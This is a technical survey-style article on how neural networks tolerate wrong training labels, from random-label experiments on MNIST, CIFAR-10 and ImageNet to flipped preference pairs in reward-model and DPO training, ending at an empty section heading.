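# Robustness of neural networks to label noise, from image classification to preference labels

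## Label noise, image classifiers and preference pairs

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning system's training data. In supervised learning, developers show a neural network many examples, each with a label meant to give the correct answer, and adjust the network until its outputs agree with the labels. Nearly every dataset contains some wrong labels. Non-expert annotators make mistakes, experts disagree on hard cases, and developers who collect pictures from the web often take labels from the surrounding text, as *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes. Checking every label by hand is expensive, so it matters how many wrong labels a network can be trained on and still learn the correct answers.

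Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and some of it shows that networks can tolerate a surprising amount of label noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) got more than 90% accuracy on handwritten digits after training with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Language models learn partly from a different kind of label, a judgement that one of two responses is better. The natural error in these labels is a reversed judgement, and it is much less obvious that a network should tolerate such reversals.

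### An image classifier and its labels

The usual small example is MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with one of ten labels, 0 to 9. Take an image of a 4. The network converts the pixel values into ten scores, one per digit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If z_k is the score of class k, its probability is

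p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose that, partway through training, the network gives this image a score of 3 for "4", 2 for "9" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 57% for "4", 21% for "9" and just under 3% for each of the rest. The top-1 prediction is the class with the highest probability, in this case "4", which is correct.

Developers train the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. For this image, the loss is 0.57 if the label is 4, 1.57 if it is 9, and 3.57 if it is 7. Each training step changes the network's weights slightly to raise the score of the labeled class and lower every other score in proportion to that class's current probability. The procedure doesn't check whether the label is correct, so if an annotator has labeled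 our 4 as a 7, the step raises the score for 7 and lowers the score for 4.

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the top-1 prediction is correct. Rolnick and colleagues corrupted only the training labels and measured accuracy on a clean test set, one without label noise. A separate clean test set is essential because a large network can memorise the wrong labels of individual training images instead of learning the general pattern. It then scores well on the noisy training set but poorly on clean images. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a network that gives our 4 a probability of 57% scores the same as one that gives it 99%.

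### Uniform, structured and instance-dependent noise

Label errors can follow different patterns, and a network may be robust to one pattern but not another, even when the same fraction of labels is wrong.

In uniform noise, each noisy label is chosen at random from all the classes, so it is sometimes correct. Rolnick and colleagues produced this noise by keeping every correctly labelled example and adding α randomly labelled ones for each. They called α the dilution ratio, and the share of labels guaranteed to be correct is 1/(1+α). With ten digit classes and α = 100, a 4 is labelled 4 about 11 times in 101 (once by guarantee and ten times by chance) and given each of the nine wrong labels about 10 times in 101. Almost nine in ten labels are wrong, but the correct label still has a plurality, meaning that it is more frequent than any single wrong one.

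Noise rates from different papers may not be directly comparable. Song and colleagues define uniform (or symmetric) noise as replacing a true label with one of the *other* classes, each with equal probability. By this definition, Rolnick's α = 100 on ten classes is a noise rate of 89%. Replacement also reduces the number of correct examples, whereas dilution leaves it unchanged.

Structured noise makes some wrong classes more likely than others, and these probabilities don't depend on the individual image. In an example from Song and colleagues, a dog is more likely to be labeled "cat" than "fish". *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives a similar example, in which annotators label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate regardless of the background or camera angle. Papers also call this pattern asymmetric, class-conditional or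 class-dependent noise.

With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the individual example. A clearly written 4 is rarely mislabeled, but one whose open top has filled in may well be labeled a 9. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) creates such cases by gradually degrading MNIST images and having a pool of classifiers label the results. This is probably the most realistic of the three patterns, since hard examples are mislabeled more often than easy ones. It is probably also the hardest to model, since a single table of error rates per class is enough to describe the other two.

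The results above don't cover an adversary who chooses label errors to do damage. Rolnick and colleagues assumed that unreliable labels come from an unknown random process.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then make it more useful through further stages of training, together called post-training. Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), divides post-training into instruction tuning on model answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. Preference tuning deals mostly with qualities that no program can verify. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly recommends practice and sleep, while another first acknowledges the stress. Neither reply is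 false, and people notice the difference at once but would struggle to write it down as a rule.

Developers therefore collect comparisons. Choosing the better of two responses is less work for a rater than grading each one. According to Lambert, the rater in most of the popular open datasets for this purpose is a strong language model. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library for this kind of training, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green".

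To learn from such pairs, a developer needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality, and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

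where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. This is softmax again, with two classes in place of ten. If "blue" has a reward of 2 and "green" a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the chance of preferring "blue" is 82%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula.

Disagreement is thus part of the model. In the example, the better response loses 18% of the time, and it would lose more often if the rewards were closer. Whether those losses are errors depends on what "correct" means, which is less clear for a reply to a nervous speaker than for a digit. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count a preference as noisy when it disagrees with the ground truth, such as the judgment of domain experts. In their experiments, the ground truth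 is a gold reward model, a scoring model that researchers treat as correct so that they can control and count the errors. By that definition, the 18% are label noise, and the noise is instance-dependent because such losses occur mostly in close comparisons.

### Reward models and DPO

A reward model is a network that learns from preference pairs to give each response a numerical score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces one number. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice:

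L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. At a margin of 1.5 the loss is 0.20, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Pairwise accuracy, the counterpart of a classifier's accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so random guessing gives 50%.

Developers then use the trained reward model to improve a language model's responses. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Best-of-N takes less compute because it doesn't train the language model further. It samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

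Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same reinforcement-learning objective: maximise the expected reward, minus β times a measure of the distance between the language model π and a reference model π₀, normally the model as it stood before preference tuning. For any reward r, the best solution has a known form,

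π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over all possible responses and therefore very expensive to estimate. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The second term is the same for both responses to a prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

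L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

The implicit reward is β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of "blue" and halved that of "green", the implicit rewards are about 0.35 and −0.35. The margin is then about 0.69, and the model's implied probability that a rater prefers "blue" is two thirds. Researchers often evaluate such training by its win rate, the fraction of the time a judge prefers the trained model's response to that of a comparison model.

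### What a flip does

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, model label noise in preference data by swapping the preferred and rejected responses with probability ε, here called the flip rate. A flipped pair might record "green" as a better continuation of "The sky is" than "blue".

The effect of a flipped pair on training follows from the loss. Let m be the margin of "blue" over "green". The correct pair contributes a loss of log(1 + exp(−m)), and the flipped pair contributes log(1 + exp(m)). Differentiating with respect to m shows that the correct pair pushes the margin up with strength 1 − σ(m), while the flipped pair pushes it down with strength σ(m). Their gradients with respect to the network's weights therefore point in opposite directions. When the network scores the two equally, m = 0 and both strengths are one half, so one flipped copy of the pair exactly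 cancels one correct copy. Once the network has learned the right order, m is positive and the flipped pair pushes harder than the correct one. At m = 1.5, the flipped pair has strength 0.82 and the correct pair 0.18.

This also applies to DPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that its updates raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. Flipping a label swaps the preferred and rejected responses. If the model already ranks "blue" first, DPO will give the flipped pair a high weight because the model's ranking disagrees with the flipped label.

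A wrong digit label is milder than a wrong preference label. A 4 labelled as a 7 is an error, but 7 is not the opposite of 4, and other mislabelled 4s may be labelled 2 or 0. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so every error produces that label. The distinction between uniform and structured noise therefore disappears, and a plurality is the same as a simple majority.

The results on image classifiers do not settle whether reward models are robust to noise in preference labels. Shen and colleagues compare the two cases, asking whether a reward model can withstand swapped preference labels as image networks withstand random labels in place of the true ones.

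Gao and colleagues estimate that 20 to 40% of the pairs in preference-tuning data are noisy. If reward models are robust to flipped labels at that rate, a developer with a fixed budget can reasonably buy more comparisons from cheap raters. Otherwise, the money is better spent on careful raters or on a training method that allows for flipped labels, since the language model will then learn the reward model's errors.

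## Memorising random labels and learning despite them, 2016 to 2018

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on entirely random labels, and the classifiers learned those labels almost perfectly. This gave good reason to think that a large share of wrong labels would ruin a neural network. A few months later, however, Rolnick and colleagues reported that similar networks could learn from the correct labels even when random ones far outnumbered them. The two results are compatible, but seeing why requires a careful look at the experimental set-ups.

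### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why neural networks work on new images. The networks often have far more adjustable weights than training examples, and classical statistics gives little reason to expect such a model to do well on new data. The usual explanations were that the architecture restricts the functions a network can learn, and that regularisation constrains the network during training. Regularisation includes weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network at each step).

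To test these explanations, they borrowed the randomisation test from statistics. They trained a network on the true labels, then trained it again with every label replaced by a random class, keeping the images, architecture and training settings the same. They drew the random labels once, before training, so each image kept the same label throughout. Since the labels now had nothing to do with the images, one might have expected training to stall.

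A reduced version of Google's Inception network reached 100% accuracy on random training labels for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. Trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network also reached 100% on the training set but scored 85.75% on the test set. Every other network tested on CIFAR-10 fitted more than 99% of the random labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The CIFAR-10 networks even fitted the training set when random pixels replaced the photographs.

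Neither explanation came out of this well. With dropout and weight decay switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels. (Weight decay did stop one CIFAR-10 network, AlexNet, from fitting them.) As for the architecture, a common way to measure how restrictive a class of functions H is uses its Rademacher complexity,

R(H) = E_σ [ sup_{h ∈ H} (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i) ]

where each σ_i is +1 or −1 at random. This is the average success of the best function in H at matching random labels on n examples. A low value guarantees that test error will be close to training error. For a network that can match any labels the value is about 1, and the guarantee is empty. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples that have d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three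 colours, that is 102,352 weights. The reduced Inception network had 1.6 million.

Zhang and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2017. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from their random-label experiment when it sets out what a theory of generalisation has to explain.

Because networks could memorise random labels, they seemed likely to learn poorly from noisy ones. A network that can fit every label does not have to separate the correct labels from the wrong ones during training, and its training loss is lowest when it fits both.

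Zhang and colleagues also tested partly random labels. They gave each CIFAR-10 label a probability p of being replaced by a random class, and varied p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p. Test error rose steadily with p, but approached the 90% expected from guessing only as p approached 1. At lower values, the networks still classified new images better than chance despite having memorised all the wrong labels, so memorisation did not erase what they had learned from the correct ones.

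In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after giving between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as the network fitted the noise. The noise also lowered the peak, so stopping training early would have avoided only part of the loss of accuracy.

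### Corruption and dilution

In these experiments, the researchers corrupted a dataset of fixed size by replacing correct labels with random ones. More corruption therefore reduced both the number and the share of correct labels, which makes it hard to tell which of the two reductions harms the network's performance.

Even so, a network can learn well when many of its training labels are wrong. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, on 50,000 MNIST digits. With correct labels, its test error was 1.01%. When they changed each label to one of the nine wrong digits with probability 0.5, the error rose to 2.29%. At a probability of 0.8 it was 8.23%, and it rose steeply only at still higher noise. At 0.9, the correct digit would be no more common than any wrong one, so the labels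 would carry no information about the digit in the image.

Rolnick and colleagues used dilution to separate the effect of losing correct examples from that of gaining wrong ones. Dilution adds randomly labelled examples and leaves every correct label in place. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, corruption with p = 0.9 leaves 6,000 labels untouched, and about 5,400 of the randomised ones are correct by chance, so about 11,400 of the 60,000 labels are correct. Dilution with α = 9 gives about 114,000 correct labels in 600,000. Both sets have 19% correct labels, but the diluted set has ten times as many of them. They concluded that losing correct examples does more damage.

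A later experiment gave consistent results. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2019) started with the clean CIFAR-10 training set and gradually replaced its images with images from web searches, about half of which had wrong labels. As the replaced share grew, accuracy fell when one web image replaced each clean image but rose when ten did, although the share of wrong labels increased in both cases. This goes beyond dilution, because ten web images include about five correct labels, while only one was removed.

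The same distinction applies to preference data. Flipping the labels of some pairs in a fixed dataset is corruption, whereas buying more comparisons from cheaper raters may be closer to dilution, because it can add correct labels as well as wrong ones.

### Uniform noise on three datasets

The best-known results of Rolnick and colleagues come from diluting three image datasets with uniform noise. The table gives the highest dilution ratio they tried on each. For ImageNet they measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five most probable classes. Random guessing scores 0.5% on that measure and 10% on the other two datasets.

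| Dataset | Classes | α | Share of labels that are correct | Share for each wrong class | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 101-layer residual | 85% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 18-layer residual | 70% (top-5) |

The dilution ratio alone is a poor guide to how hard these tasks are. On MNIST at α = 100, the correct label is only 10% more frequent than each wrong one. On CIFAR-10 it is twice as frequent. On ImageNet the random labels are spread over 1,000 classes, so the correct label is about 200 times as frequent as each wrong one, even though five labels in six are wrong. MNIST, by far the easiest of the three datasets, is therefore the only one on which Rolnick and colleagues came near the point where the correct label stops being the most common. Their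 results do not show how well a network would do on photographs with so small a margin.

Architecture made a large difference. On MNIST, the accuracy of a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, dropped quickly as noise increased and was about 40% at α = 100. Multilayer perceptrons with one, two and four hidden layers declined more slowly, and the convolutional network more slowly still. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer residual network, which has shortcuts between layers, was more robust to noise than convolutional networks of four and six layers.

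Rolnick and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be more robust to label noise, which is the opposite of what the worry about memorisation suggests, since larger networks can memorise more. Arpit and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, where networks needed more hidden units to reach their best performance when the training set contained noise. They guessed that a network with spare capacity can fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the rest. For random labels on CIFAR-10, though, they saw no relation between size and accuracy. The architectures that Rolnick and colleagues compared differ in kind as well as in size, so their results don't show that size alone gives robustness.

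### Structured noise and unrelated images

Real annotators don't pick wrong labels uniformly, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured noise, using MNIST, the four-layer convolutional network and a fixed dilution ratio of 20. With uniform noise, 14.3% of labels are correct and each wrong digit gets 9.5%. A parameter δ sets how strongly the noise favours some wrong digits over others. The noise is uniform at δ = 0. At δ = 1, the most common wrong digit is as frequent as the correct one, and the frequencies of the other wrong digits decrease in equal steps.

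They ran this in three versions. In one, the wrong labels favoured the digits most easily confused with the true one, in another they favoured the digits least easily confused with it, and in the third the order of preference was random. To find out which digits a network tends to confuse, they trained one repeatedly on a small part of MNIST and recorded its errors.

In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was almost 1, and then it fell. The fall is unavoidable, because if images of a 4 are labelled "4" and "9" equally often, the labels don't indicate which is right. More surprisingly, accuracy stayed close to that level even when the correct label was only slightly more common than a wrong one. With preference pairs, correct and wrong labels become equally common when half of the pairs are flipped.

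The order of the wrong digits mattered little, though random order seemed to do slightly more harm than a bias towards easily confused digits. Rolnick and colleagues suggested that this might help explain why networks often learn well from real noisy datasets, in which errors tend to fall on related classes. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the difference was small and was found with one network on one set of digits. The experiment also has no bearing on instance-dependent noise.

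An image can also be mislabelled because it belongs to none of the classes, as when a web search for "cat" returns a picture of a sofa. Rolnick and colleagues imitated this by adding images from elsewhere to CIFAR-10 and giving them random CIFAR-10 labels. When the added images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network fell only about half as much as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. When they were white noise with the same average brightness and contrast as the photographs, accuracy didn't fall at any ratio of added to original images.

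A wrong label may mainly affect how a network classifies images similar to the mislabelled one. A network can easily tell static from a photograph, so what it learns about static has little effect on how it classifies cats, whereas a cat labelled "truck" contradicts the correctly labelled cats. Rolnick and colleagues therefore regarded their main experiments, in which every image with a noisy label belonged to one of the classes, as a kind of worst case, and expected results on natural datasets to fall between those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

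### How many correct labels are needed

Networks need more clean labels to tolerate more noise. Rolnick and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with varying numbers of clean labels and found a threshold at each noise level. Below it the network did badly, and well above it extra data hardly helped. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels per clean one (α = 10), and about 10,000 with 50 (α = 50). Counting the random labels, the training set had to grow from 22,000 to 510,000 examples. A residual network on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

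The number of clean labels needed grew slightly faster than in proportion to α. A calculation by Guan and colleagues helps to explain the trend. They measured the value of a noisy label by its mutual information with the true label, which is how much seeing the noisy label reduces uncertainty about the correct class. With ten equally common classes, a label that is always correct carries ln 10, or about 2.3 units. A label that is wrong 80% of the time, with the errors spread evenly, carries 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 such labels should be worth 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or about 1,150 correct ones. When they trained networks to check, the figure was about 1,000.

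The same formula gives 0.031 units per label for MNIST at α = 10 and 0.0016 at α = 50, a 19-fold drop. The training set that Rolnick and colleagues needed grew 23-fold, so the formula accounts for most of the increase. When α is large, the information in each label is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + α)², so the number of labels needed grows roughly as (1 + α)². The training set contains 1 + α labels for each clean example, so the number of clean examples needed grows roughly in proportion to α.

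The robustness to "an essentially arbitrary amount of label noise" that Rolnick and colleagues described therefore depends on their condition that there are enough clean labels. On the trend above, 90% accuracy at α = 100 requires a little over 20,000 clean digits, and MNIST has 60,000. With only a few hundred, the network would have failed at much lower noise levels.

### Repeated images and tuned learning rates

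Two details of the set-up are easy to miss, and both affect how far the results carry over to other cases.

Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled examples to MNIST by reusing its images. Each image appeared once with its correct label and many more times with labels drawn at random. At α = 100, each image appeared about 101 times. Diluting the dataset that much without repeating an image would have required six million more digits.

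A network can't memorise such a training set in the way that Zhang and colleagues observed, because it produces one set of probabilities per image and the same image appears with conflicting labels. The best it can do is match the frequencies of each image's labels. Repetition therefore removes the main danger that the random-label experiment had revealed. A network that reaches 91% accuracy at α = 100 must also be combining evidence from many images, rather than learning the most common label for each image separately. At that noise level, the correct digit's lead is small and the label counts vary by chance, so the correct digit would be the most common label for only about one image in six.

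Rolnick and colleagues ran a control to test whether repeating images produced the effect. They took 2,500 MNIST images with correct labels and added noisy examples, either by repeating those images or by using other MNIST images once each. Accuracy was essentially the same, which is good evidence that repetition doesn't produce the effect. But MNIST had only 57,500 other training images, at most 23 for each clean one, so the control can't have covered the ratio of 100. Guan and colleagues provide some independent support, since they used each image with a single label and corrupted the labels only once, so that the network couldn't average the errors away. However, their network was much smaller than those of Zhang and colleagues, and so less able to memorise.

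The second detail is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues left their settings unchanged when they randomised the labels. Rolnick and colleagues trained a separate network at each noise level for each of four learning rates, from 0.01 to 0.5, and reported the best result. The best rate tended to be lower when the labels were noisier. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network did best at a rate of 1 with clean labels, but training at that rate became unstable once they added noise. The published accuracies therefore show what a network can achieve after tuning. Someone who kept the settings that worked on clean data could get considerably lower accuracy, and choosing better settings requires at least a small set of trustworthy labels.

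Batch size, the number of examples the network averages over in each step, also matters. The main experiments used 128. When Rolnick and colleagues varied it from 32 to 256 on MNIST, larger batches gave better accuracy under noise, which they attributed to the effects of random labels roughly cancelling out within a batch. They also imitated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy then didn't fall as α rose.

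Rolnick and colleagues excluded adversarial noise from their claims, which matters for later arguments about AI alignment that draw on their results. They also noted that clean labels always did better than noisy ones for the same amount of training data, and left others to work out when noisy labels are worth buying. The figures from Guan and colleagues allow a rough estimate for MNIST. If it takes 60,000 labels that are 80% wrong to match 1,000 correct ones, the noisy labels are the better buy only if each costs less than a sixtieth as much, even before counting the cost of 59,000 additional images.

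## Why image classifiers tolerate random labels, explanations since 2017

Rolnick and colleagues explained their results by suggesting that randomly labelled examples pull a network in every direction, so their effects roughly cancel and the small surplus of correct labels decides what the network learns. Other researchers have since studied the order in which networks learn and what they would learn from unlimited data. The explanations are compatible, but each covers only part of the evidence, and a 2026 experiment has weakened one of the best established.

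### Random labels that cancel

Suppose a dataset has K classes and α randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. An image of class c then has the label c with probability 1/(1+α) + α/(K(1+α)), and each wrong label with probability α/(K(1+α)). Averaging the cross-entropy loss over these possible labels gives what Rolnick and colleagues called the noisy loss:

H_α = −(1/(1+α)) log p_c − (α/(K(1+α))) Σ_k log p_k

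The first term is the ordinary loss for the correct label, divided by 1 + α. The second comes from the random labels and is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability.

Training changes the scores according to the gradient of this loss. Let y_k be 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. With clean labels, the gradient with respect to the score z_k is p_k − y_k. With noisy labels it is

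∂H_α/∂z_k = (1/(1+α)) (p_k − y_k) + (α/(1+α)) (p_k − 1/K)

An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 1/K, which makes the second term zero. The random labels then cancel exactly, leaving the clean gradient divided by 1 + α. At α = 100, the scores initially move in the same direction as with clean labels, but the gradient is only about 1% as large.

Rolnick and colleagues concluded that, with large batches, extra noise only shrinks the true gradient and leaves its direction alone. This holds at the start of training but not later. As the network grows more confident, the second term pushes it back towards equal probabilities, and the two terms balance when

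p_c = (1 + α/K)/(1+α)

and every wrong class has a probability of (α/K)/(1+α). These are simply the frequencies of the labels. Take the earlier image of a 4, to which a half-trained network gave probabilities of 57% for "4" and 21% for "9". With α = 10, the balance point is 18% for "4" and 9% for each other digit. The network is already more confident than the noisy labels warrant, so an average step now lowers the score for "4", where a clean step would raise it.

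The reversal lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change its top-1 prediction, because the correct class is still the most probable one at the balance point. The correct class's score exceeds each of the others by log(1 + K/α), where K is the number of classes and α is the number of random labels per clean label. This gap is 5.3 for ImageNet at α = 5, 0.69 for CIFAR-10 at α = 10, and 0.095 for MNIST at α = 100, so on MNIST an error of a tenth of a unit in the scores can change the prediction.

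This also explains why accuracy didn't fall when Rolnick and colleagues trained on the noisy loss itself, which imitates an infinitely large batch. The minimum of that loss has the right answer on top whatever the value of α. (Practitioners know the same loss as label smoothing, and use it in much milder doses to keep networks from becoming overconfident.)

Random labels cancel only roughly in a finite batch. With 128 examples and α = 100, an average batch contains 1.3 examples whose labels are guaranteed to be correct. Rolnick and colleagues described this as a reduction in the effective batch size, meaning that a large noisy batch gives a training step no more reliable than a small clean one would. They gave no formula, but a rough one can be derived for the start of training. Noise divides the average gradient by 1 + α and leaves the spread between examples about the same. Averaging over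 B examples reduces the random error by a factor of √B, so keeping the same ratio of signal to error requires a batch (1 + α)² times as large, or 121 times as large at α = 10.

On this account, larger batches and lower learning rates should both help with noisy labels, and Rolnick and colleagues found that they do. Developers commonly reduce the learning rate when they reduce the batch size, and Rolnick and colleagues expected the same rule to apply to the effective batch size. At a low learning rate, the weights hardly change between steps, so the errors of many small batches can average out as they would in one large batch.

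However, the noisy loss is an average over an endless supply of labels. If every image has one fixed label and the network sees the pair hundreds of times, the formula does not rule out fitting that label, which Zhang and colleagues had shown networks can do. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses the contrasting case in theory, with labels that flip at random during training. Memorisation of noise then oscillates within a fixed range, while the useful signal grows until it levels off. Rolnick's repeated images, each with many conflicting labels, probably benefited from something similar.

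### Learning the pattern before the exceptions

When each image has a single label, the order of learning matters. Arpit and colleagues found that accuracy peaks before a network has fitted the noise. After the peak, as the network fitted the wrong labels, there was a sharp rise in the share of held-out images whose predicted class would change with a tiny change to the pixels. This suggests that the network was drawing much more convoluted boundaries between classes. Dropout slowed the memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. The early peak in accuracy is still a common starting point for research. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), for example, begins from it and measures memorisation by how far predictions depend on the recorded label once the true class is known.

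Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed a reason why networks fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. Each training step follows the sum of the gradients from individual examples. Suppose the network could fit one image equally well by changing either of two sets of weights, but only one set would also help with a second image. That set receives both gradients, so it changes twice as fast. Correctly labelled 4s have much more in common that the network can use in this way than a 4 labelled "7" and another labelled "2" do.

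This idea fits the observation that training on noisier data takes more clean labels. Suppose there are α random labels for every correct one, and all gradients have equal length. If the gradients from n correct examples point the same way, their sum is n times as long as one gradient. If the gradients from the αn random examples are at right angles to each other, their sum is only √(αn) times as long. The correct examples then outweigh the random ones when n > √(αn), or n > α. The number of correct labels needed should therefore grow in proportion to α, which is close to what Rolnick and colleagues found. The calculation doesn't give a useful estimate of the actual number, which was in the thousands, because real gradients are neither perfectly aligned nor at right angles.

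Chatterjee tested the theory by training a network with one hidden layer on MNIST with 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels shuffled. The network learned correctly labelled examples faster than mislabelled ones. At 25% and 50% noise, the correctly labelled examples accounted for most of the early fall in the loss, and the mislabelled examples accounted for more of it later. At 75%, the mislabelled examples contributed more from the start because there were so many of them. The average correctly labelled example still contributed more than the average mislabelled one, but the statistical evidence for this difference was not overwhelming. The direct evidence for the theory is therefore weakest at the noise levels closest to those of Rolnick and colleagues.

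### Two proofs of early learning

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that a network can pass through a stage of training in which it predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabeled ones. The proof assumes that the data form tight, well-separated clusters and that all the examples in a cluster have the same true class. Each class is represented by a number between −1 and 1. The network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer, and gradient descent on the squared error trains only the weights leading into that layer.

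Suppose that up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are changed. If ρ is at most an eighth of the smallest gap between two class values, then after a certain number of steps the network very probably gives the true class for every point near a cluster centre, including the training examples with wrong labels.

Li and colleagues' proof depends on how far the weights have to move. Points in one cluster are nearly identical, so a small change to the weights can shift the output for all of them together. Giving one point a different output from its neighbours requires a much larger change. They proved that to fit two differently labelled points a distance r apart, the weights must move a distance at least proportional to 1/r. Gradient descent makes the small change first, and early stopping ends training before the weights have moved far enough to fit points labelled differently from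 their neighbours.

They also checked whether real images have a similar structure. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cars, they computed how each output of a network responds to each of its roughly 270,000 weights. Only 10 to 20 independent directions of change in the weights had more than a tenth of the effect of the strongest one. A few directions therefore account for most of the change in the outputs, as the proof requires.

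The theorem covers only small amounts of noise. With K evenly spaced classes, the limit is 1/(4(K−1)), which is 25% for two classes and 2.8% for ten. But the theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the errors, as long as no cluster exceeds the limit. This is an advantage over the cancellation argument, which doesn't cover such errors.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, showed that even a linear classifier can learn the true classes before it fits the wrong labels. Their classifier separates two clouds of points in a space with almost as many dimensions as points, and a fixed share of the points have random labels. If the clouds are compact enough, the classifier soon predicts the true class of more than 99.99% of the mislabelled points. If training continues indefinitely, it fits every wrong label.

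Classifiers start memorising wrong labels after they learn the correct pattern because the mislabelled examples' share of the gradient grows during training. At first, every example contributes about equally, so the correctly labelled majority determines what the classifier learns. Once it has learned the pattern, most of the gradient comes from the mislabelled examples. Flipped preference pairs likewise contribute more to the gradient once a network has learned the right order.

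Liu and colleagues turned this into a training method, early-learning regularisation. It keeps a running average a of the network's past probabilities for each image and adds a term to the loss:

λ log(1 − Σ_k p_k a_k)

"Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels" (2020) adds a term to the loss that favours outputs that agree with the network's earlier ones. The term maintains the influence of correctly labelled examples on training and counteracts that of mislabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a 34-layer residual network from 82% to 89% with 40% symmetric noise, and from 54% to 74% with 80% noise. Since the architecture and training data stayed the same, this is good evidence that memorisation was lowering the ordinary network's accuracy.

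The 54% figure is also a reason to be cautious about relying on cancellation, because at 80% noise the correct label is still more than twice as common as any wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues reached 85% on CIFAR-10 when the correct label had a smaller lead, but they had many more correct labels, repeated images, a deeper network and a tuned learning rate.

### Whether memorisation does harm

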